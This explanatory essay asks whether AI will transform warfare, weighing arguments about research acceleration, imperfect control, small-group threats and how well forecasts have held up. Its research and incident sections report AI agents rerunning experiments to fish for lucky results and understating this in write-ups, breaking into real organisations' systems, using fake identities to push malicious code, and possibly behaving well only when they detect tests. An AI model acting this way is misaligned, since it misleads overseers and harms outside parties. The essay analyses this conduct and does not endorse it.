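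In other respects the comparison is weak. Biddle's simulations suggest that the Americans would have suffered heavy losses with the same technology against an enemy who made no basic mistakes, so the war shows what a technological lead does against an unskilled army. Before the war, the Coalition had also spent more than ten years and a great deal of money assembling the tanks, aircraft and trained crews that gave it its advantage. A country that pulled ahead in AI research would at first have only better software and designs.

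Iraq had no nuclear weapons, could not strike the United States, and gave the Coalition almost six months to gather its forces in Saudi Arabia. The Coalition's leaders also chose to stop after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. So the war provides little evidence about the fourth premise, which concerns nuclear-armed rivals and total victory.

Other countries also had decades to respond. Malkasian, in a paper for the Japanese defence institute NIDS, writes that Russia and China saw a revolutionary advance in 1991 and began gradually adapting their armed forces. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that they would not get decades next time. This depends entirely on how much AI speeds up research, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

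### What AI research by AI looked like in 2026

The hardest test so far is Epoch AI's, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch tested whether a model could discover something as useful as a recent human invention it had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on AI training chips, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

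Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods at similar running times and excluded gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and Sol had apparently copied even that from earlier methods.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5's transcript describes the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better than the first two but still fell short of it, so carrying out a known idea was also hard for them.

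*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how another team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. The study explains that earlier tests had looked more promising because they mostly set narrow tasks on which success was easy to check.

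Studies of people working with AI point the other way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus users got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Both groups had AI, so the result measures the difference between two models of the same year.

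Between August and October 2026 METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that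 the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

The Epoch and METR results are compatible. Epoch asked models to supply the idea, the experiments and the judgement on their own, whereas people at Anthropic supplied much of the judgement and had newer, unreleased models. So AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026, though the models tested could not yet do that research unaided.

METR's view has shifted quickly. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but called the company's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from that July's models as low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

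### How much labour a doubling takes

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, worked out what a doubling implies about researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). An AI model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units a year to four while computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before.

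Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in the sense that

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computers, tripling the rate of discovery then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for other assumptions, she puts the range at four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelve times. She stresses that all of this is very uncertain.

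Cotra finds the result alarming because the acceleration could compound. If it does, she writes, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But by the same equations, the next step would take far more labour. For AI to improve ten times as fast as before, algorithms would have to contribute 19 units a year instead of one. That would take 19 × 19, or about 360 times the original labour, even before ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner, who imagines 100 million automated researchers, would not find that impossible. But if experiments need more computers, no amount of labour would be enough, and the square-root formula would overstate what extra labour can achieve.

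### From a research lead to a won war

Even if AI makes research very fast, somebody still has to build what it designs. Aschenbrenner expects robots to multiply factories until the economy grows by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, output would grow by about 70 per cent in two years and nearly fourteenfold in ten. The huge numbers of interceptors and drones he describes would therefore take most of a decade of growth, but he claims that a lead of about one to three years would be decisive. Hacking needs no factory, so it is the most plausible way for a short lead to do serious damage.

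New weapons also need testing. Simulations help when engineers already understand the physics, but a missile that relies on something new needs flight tests. The behaviour Epoch recorded makes testing more important, because a research agent that picks out lucky runs could make a bad weapon look good. A force would then have to learn to use the new weapons, although autonomous weapons would shorten the training.

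Meanwhile, rivals could steal the lead. Aschenbrenner himself argues that poor security at American laboratories makes this easy for China. He thinks a spy could pass on the key algorithms in an hour's conversation, and that a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could begin the same rapid research at once. He was calling for better security, but his argument also implies that a lead in AI is easier to lose than a lead in aircraft carriers, which can't be copied like computer files.

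Rivals could also sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could give one state dominance, but conclude that other states would not allow it. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to race ahead alone would face cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, physical attacks on its data centres. They hope the threat will deter states from trying.

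This deterrent can work only if rivals know when someone is about to pull ahead. METR's researchers had the company's cooperation and eleven weeks, and could still only estimate that the acceleration was somewhere between almost none and nearly threefold. Foreign spies would probably do worse. A government that misjudged the timing would either miss its chance to act or risk starting a war over a rival that was not about to win.

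Aschenbrenner argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation could be overcome because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them. But better sensors would still face the limits on finding submarines under water, and a mouse-sized drone does not carry enough energy to cross an ocean. For missile defence, he points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles. The remaining 1% is about three missiles, and the defence would have been a failure if those had carried nuclear warheads.

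There is therefore good evidence for a weak form of the research argument's first premise, but almost none for its last. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's forecasts with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The essay's claims about war depend on what rival governments would do, which is closer to politics than to computing.

### Systems that their makers only partly control

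A missile designer specifies how the missile should respond to its sensors. Nobody specifies most of what a language model does. Engineers train it on a huge quantity of text and then reward the kinds of answer they want, and its tendencies emerge from that process. The argument that this breaks with the past has four premises:

1. AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal.
2. Training gives them tendencies that influence those choices.
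3. Their makers can shape the tendencies only imperfectly and cannot reliably inspect them.
4. So an armed force that uses agents may find them doing harmful things that nobody ordered, even when they are working properly.

War elephants are a counterexample to the claim that no earlier weapon had dispositions, since they panicked and trampled their own side. Soldiers have dispositions too, and armies have learned to manage them with discipline, training and courts. But officers understand soldiers because they are human themselves, and an AI system can act in thousands of copies that share the same fault, which neither elephants nor soldiers can do.

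Real incidents provided evidence for the argument in 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth case and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

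Anthropic's four cases do not show that the models knowingly attacked real victims. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The testers had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. However, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to Anthropic's operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

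A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to excuse. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and this time it had deliberately left the internet on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake identities to submit malicious code to a real software project (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. The institute says no harm resulted.

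Neither figure shows how often an agent would exceed its orders in a war. The 21 per cent applies to one model in one setting with its safeguards off. Most of the 481 million transcripts, which included four cases, gave the model no opportunity to exceed its orders. Agents would be more likely to do so on a military network than in an office, though, because armed forces would want agents without safeguards against hacking and would give them real targets.

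Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing tests. The second possibility would undermine the way armed forces approve weapons. An army can learn what to expect in battle by test-firing a thousand shells, because shells behave the same in both settings, but it would learn very little about an agent's behavior in war from a thousand good results if the agent behaved well because it had detected a test.

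### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If a model's tendencies come from training, whoever trains it has some influence over what an armed force can do with it. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such influence in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

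In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

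Rejecting a company's limits on use is consistent with calling its influence over the product dangerous, if the government wants sole control. A supplier that cares how customers use its model, and can train the model to refuse some uses, could impose in training the limits that it failed to get in a contract. By making this argument, the government concedes that a maker can shape what a model will and will not do.

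Sceptics can point out that governments have always depended on suppliers. A company that makes fighter aircraft can withhold spare parts or software updates, and buyers of American jets have worried about that for years. But a jet with its spare parts responds to its pilot's controls, while an AI model may not do what its user intends. A government that trained its own model would no longer depend on a supplier, but it would still have to shape the model's tendencies with the same imperfect methods.

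Of the four arguments, this one relies least on systems that don't exist yet. Agents with imperfectly shaped tendencies already exist, and people have seen them do harmful things that nobody asked for. How much this would matter in war depends on how much authority armed forces give them. So far, agents have changed only the tools that armed forces use, and a person still approves the strikes.

### Mass destruction by small groups

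In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, named five dangers for governments to prepare for. They are sudden wonder weapons, shifts in national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself. The third has the least to do with armies:

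1. Building a weapon of mass destruction takes rare expertise, which has kept it out of reach of most small groups.
2. Advanced AI could supply that expertise to anybody, like a patient teacher who answers every question.
3. Some of these weapons, above all biological ones, do not need materials as scarce as enriched uranium.
4. So a small group could kill on a scale that only states have managed.

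If this happened, it would break the pattern by changing whether wars are fought and who fights them. Nuclear deterrence works because a government has a country to lose. A group with no territory has much less to lose, and it is hard to trace a germ to whoever released it.

The record of attacks with germs supports the first premise, but also shows how much else an attacker needs. In the early 1990s the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently killed nobody. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

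Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that having money and scientists is not enough, because much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory practice, which written advice cannot replace. Epoch's results also suggest that today's AI agents make mistakes that only an expert would catch. But a system able to look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, as an experienced teacher does, could pass on some of the skill that Aum's scientists lacked.

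Governments and companies can make this harder, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous questions and by checking orders for genetic material. Refusals protect people only while the best models stay on a company's servers, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. The strongest openly available models are some months behind the leading ones. Defenders will also have AI, which could speed up vaccine design. But the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in Western countries eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, while the virus spread to most of the world in only a few weeks.

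An engineered epidemic has, to some degree, three of the four features that set the atomic bomb apart from the bomber. A few releases might be enough, a population can shelter only at great cost, and the worst could be over before a vaccine arrives. It lacks the fourth because nobody has measured what such a weapon would do. Any precise estimate of the danger is therefore doubtful, but this is no reason to dismiss the danger.

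The evidence is much better for hacking. The 2026 incidents show that models can already break into real companies, which used to take a skilled person. Black expects AI to spread military capabilities faster and to strengthen non-state groups. So far that has meant more crime and disruption, and no cyberattack has killed people on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

### What each argument still needs

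| Argument | What agents have done by late 2026 | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Finished many well-defined tasks that take a person a day; fell short of Epoch's standard for employees | Systems that need no checker, and robots for physical work |
| Growing research lead | Helped one company improve its models about twice as fast | Systems that do research unaided, and factories able to keep up |
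| Imperfect control | Broke into outside systems that were not part of the test | Nothing new, only more authority for agents |
| Small groups | Hacked real companies | For germs, a system that can teach laboratory skill to novices |

Some of these arguments also weaken each other. A country can keep a decisive lead only if its rivals cannot copy its AI, while small groups become dangerous only if powerful AI spreads widely. Both could happen in turn, with one country ahead for a few months before everyone else catches up, but that country would have to win within those months. A leading country also cannot be sure how large its lead is if its research agents overstate their results. If it attacked based on their reports, it would learn the true size of its lead only in combat.

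## Which forecasting rules held up, and what do they say about AI?

A government cannot wait for superhuman AI to exist before deciding how seriously to take the arguments about it. It has to forecast, and people who forecast new weapons have mostly relied on a few simple rules:

1. Expect little change, because most announced revolutions disappoint.
2. Judge each technology by its physical limits, such as the weight of armour or the distance light travels in water.
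3. Extend a measured trend, as forecasters did with the number of components on a chip.
4. Generalise from the latest one-sided war.
5. Ask how the opponent will respond.
6. Ask what the technology allows in combination with other technologies and with new organisation.
7. Ask whether any defence exists in principle.

### Scoring the rules

Scoring a rule requires questions whose answers are now known. These five take one question from each of five cases:

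- The RMA of the 1990s: would precision weapons and networks give the United States short, decisive wars? No.
- Bombers in the 1930s: would air raids knock Britain out of a war within weeks? No.
- Nuclear weapons: would the atomic bomb change what armed forces are for? Yes.
- Drones: would cheap drones change how armies fight in Ukraine? Yes.
- AI progress: would AI models match experts on hard tests of mathematics and programming by 2026? Yes.

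In the table, "right" means someone who applied the rule honestly at the time would probably have reached the correct answer. "Mixed" means the rule gave conflicting answers, and "silent" means there was nothing to apply it to.

| Rule | RMA | Bombers | Nuclear weapons | Drones | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect little change | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Physical limits | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Silent |
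| Extend a trend | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed | Right |
| Latest one-sided war | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed | Mixed | Silent |
| Opponent's response | Right | Right | Mixed | Mixed | Silent |
| Combination and organisation | Right | Mixed | Right | Right | Right |
| Defence in principle | Right | Right | Right | Mixed | Silent |

The rule "expect little change" always gives the same forecast, so it was right when little changed and wrong otherwise. Checking physical limits correctly showed that faster chips would not make armour lighter. It would also have shown British officials how little damage a ton of bombs does, if anyone had tested one on a building. But this rule did not predict the importance of cheap drones, because none of their parts was remarkable on its own.

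Forecasts that extended a trend in weapons failed mostly because the trend measured something different from the outcome being predicted. Forecasters used progress in chips to predict victory, or casualties per ton of bombs in 1917 to predict the collapse of a city. Generalising from one-sided wars produced the worst forecasts. After the Gulf War, forecasters wrongly expected later wars to be short. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 rightly suggested that drones mattered, but the large TB2 drone, which got much of the credit, did not last long over Ukraine.

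People who ask how the opponent will respond can reach different answers. Nimitz expected someone to find a defence against the atomic bomb, while Brodie expected retaliation. In Ukraine the same question correctly pointed to jamming, but drone makers then found ways to counter it. Asking about combinations worked well, though Douhet had also imagined a new organisation, an independent air force, and still expected far too much from bombers. Asking about defences correctly separated the atomic bomb from everything else. It also suggests that drones should become less effective, since soldiers can hide from them and shoot them down, but this has not happened after almost five years of war.

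Some of these scores are too high. The question about defences comes largely from Brodie's work on the atomic bomb, so it was bound to fit that case. The five cases are also famous, and three of them brought revolutionary change, compared with only about a tenth of the areas on O'Hanlon's list.

Three of the rules that did well on weapons can't be used to forecast AI progress. Two of them depend on an enemy or a defence, and progress on a mathematics test involves neither. Those two become useful again once somebody uses AI against an opponent.

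### The tournament that underrated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with four results in AI. The percentages below are the chances each group gave to progress as large as what happened.

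| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters gave the olympiad result about a one-in-forty chance. Similar models were improving on all the tests at once, so the four results are not independent, and this was closer to one large mistake than to four. But forecasters had made the same mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a similar contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first.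 By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Both technologies need large plants, steel and a great deal of energy, so the same forecasters who had been too doubtful about software were too hopeful about heavy industry. O'Hanlon's errors had a somewhat similar pattern.

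Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple computer rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Forecasts made since 2022

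The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, whose benchmark forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) were among the more optimistic, had given this only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from a regular survey of experts, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

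People who already expected rapid progress did better over short periods. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter about AI, forecast that year's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the outcomes:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
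| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were close on most of the tests. They were much less accurate about money, where their forecasts were too low, and public opinion, where they were too high. The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

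Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described AI automating its own development during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario had a model scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

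AI forecasts have therefore erred in both directions, but the largest errors came from people who doubted the trend. Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would settle about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. A score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent has doubled, and if it keeps doubling it will reach 64 per cent in four more steps. Someone who expects it to gain two points at each step would predict only 12 per cent.

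### The AI Futures revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so its 2026 updates show how stable they are. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

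Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds because METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance.

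The revised forecast is about AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Kokotajlo, who had expected it sooner than the other authors, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

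They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for AI that replaces the best AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Their own model, kept to runs that match the new speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight-line extension of the recent pace in research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| A trend in how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| A trend in how much employees say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

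The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them assume the same recent acceleration will continue, and much of the data comes from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways. Lifland and colleagues haven't determined why their model was wrong.

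The group's earlier errors don't help much in judging the new dates, because they went in opposite directions. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress in 2025, and the August 2026 model underestimated it in November. A forecaster who changes a date by a year or more after one report was overconfident before the report and may still be. But several outcomes between 2027 and 2030 would fit the recent trend, and a defence planner would face much the same decisions in all of them.

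Other experts expect a longer wait. In spring 2026, the same regular panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That survey closed six months before METR's report, and the panel had already underestimated progress on a nearer-term question. Its median expert expected the longest programming task that a model could finish 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but one model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

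A good short-term record does not show whom to believe about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate on the questions already answered were about as worried about long-term risks as the others.

### Why "expect little change" failed on AI

The rule "expect little change" did well on weapons because most weapons change slowly. A ship or an armoured vehicle takes a decade or more to develop, serves for thirty years, and depends on materials and fuels that engineers have already pushed close to their limits. The rule also did well in much of the 2022 tournament, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly from year to year.

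Designers make AI tests hard enough that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom. Companies then compete to raise those scores, using computing power that grows several times over in a few years, and they can release a new model within months. A forecasting rule that predicts no change is nearly certain to be wrong about such a test, just as it would have been wrong in 1990 about the price of computer memory.

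Neither record settles how AI will affect war. Weapons forecasts were scored mostly on whether a technology came to exist or how much it improved, while AI forecasts were scored mostly on tests with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that even tests built to imitate AI research have much cleaner tasks and quicker feedback than the real work. Battles are messier still because the enemy hides and lies.

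The closest evidence on AI's real effects is economic, and it is mixed. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew nearly fivefold in 2025, which suggests that customers found the models useful sooner than almost anyone had predicted. But Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he sees none. If firms have adopted AI this quickly without much visible change in the economy, armed forces could also adopt it quickly with little visible effect. However, a single advantage can decide a war, as Prussia's use of the telegraph in 1870 suggests, while economic figures average over millions of firms.

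### Which past cases are comparable?

A base rate depends on which past cases are counted, and AI fits on several lists of cases. If AI is a weapon, the comparable cases are weapons such as the machine gun, the tank and the guided bomb. Most of these changed battles for a while, then lost much of their effect as armies adapted. A forecaster using this list would expect a small chance of lasting change.

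If AI is a general-purpose technology, the comparable cases are steam, electricity and the computer. All of them changed society enormously, usually after decades. These cases suggest that AI is likely to change society greatly but unlikely to do so quickly. But historians don't call a technology general-purpose until it has spread, so the list leaves out inventions that looked equally promising and failed.

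If AI is a new kind of agent, it has few precedents. People brought horses and elephants into war, and the animals stayed under human command. But when humans appeared among the other animals, they came to dominate them. These two cases lead to opposite forecasts, and more evidence from tank battles would not help us choose between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to make a similar choice on a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave these chances for how AI will rank in 2040:

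| Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Credit cards or anything less important | 30% | 34.5% |

The panel was divided over which kind of past case AI resembles, and over nine months its view shifted towards cases with a larger impact. The most common first choice among superforecasters was the level of credit cards in the summer of 2025 and the level of electricity by spring 2026. These answers are about society as a whole. Credit cards and electricity reached armies by very different routes, and neither the rise of agriculture nor that of humans is much help in predicting who would win a war in 2035.

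The best list of past cases depends on the question. Computing is the best guide to how fast the tools will improve, but electricity is more useful for judging how soon armies will get the full benefit. Past weapons are the best guide to how opponents will respond. Forecasters have no good list for systems that pursue aims of their own, so any precise base rate would be made up.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

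Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10 announced revolutions in warfare turns out to be real, and that a rival's new AI system does extremely well in a large exercise. Suppose also that such a result is three times as likely when the revolution is real (60 per cent) as when it is not (20 per cent).

Suppose 100 revolutions are announced and ten are real. Six of the ten real ones produce an impressive exercise, and so do 18 of the other 90. Of the 24 that produce one, six are real. An impressive exercise therefore raises the chance that a revolution is real from 10 to 25 per cent. The revolution is still probably not real, because most announced revolutions are not.

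The starting figure matters at least as much as the evidence. With the same exercise, different lists of comparable cases lead to very different answers:

| Share of comparable cases that were real | Chance after the exercise |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% |
| 1 in 3 | 60% |
| 1 in 2 | 75% |

Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same exercise and still disagree widely. Arguing about the exercise will not help them much until they have discussed which past cases each has in mind.

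More evidence can bring them closer together if it is independent. A second result that is also three times as likely if the revolution is real as if it is not would raise an estimate of 25 per cent to 50 per cent. If that result came from the same exercise, or from an analyst who had relied on the first report, it would add almost nothing. The dates in the AI Futures revision are likewise not independent of one another.

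### What each mistake costs

A chance of 1 in 4 does not say what to do. That depends on what a government would lose by preparing for a revolution that never comes, and on what it would lose by ignoring one that does. A simple test is to divide the cost of a preparation by the loss it would prevent if the revolution is real. The preparation is worth making if the chance is higher than the result. The numbers here are invented too, in billions of dollars:

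| Preparation | Cost | Loss prevented if the revolution is real | Worth making above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI agents in exercises and train units to fight against them | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Rebuild most of the army around autonomous weapons | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Attack a rival's data centres before it pulls ahead | 500 | 600 | 83% |

At a probability of 1 in 4, the exercises are clearly worthwhile and the other two steps are not. The exercises would be worthwhile even at the sceptical 1 in 50 in the earlier table, so supporters and opponents of the continuity argument can agree on a good deal of preparation without agreeing about AI. The attack would be worthwhile only with near certainty about a rival's progress, which no government is likely to have. It could also turn out far worse than the table assumes if the rival has nuclear weapons.

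The calculation leaves out the harm done by preparing for the wrong thing, which history shows to be important. British officials before the Blitz, the US Air Force before Vietnam and the planners of Future Combat Systems all correctly expected change but misjudged what would change. Preparations that are useful in several futures avoid much of this harm. Headquarters that can still work when their software fails, for example, would be useful whether AI changes war a great deal or turns out to be unreliable.

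Finding out more is also usually cheap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting contests about events six to 24 months away, with a record of who was right. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, too late to help anyone deciding now whether to believe a forecast for 2027. Armed forces could run such contests on their own exercises, asking officers each year to predict how many drones one operator will control in the next exercise, or how often a staff using AI will beat one without it, and publishing the scores.
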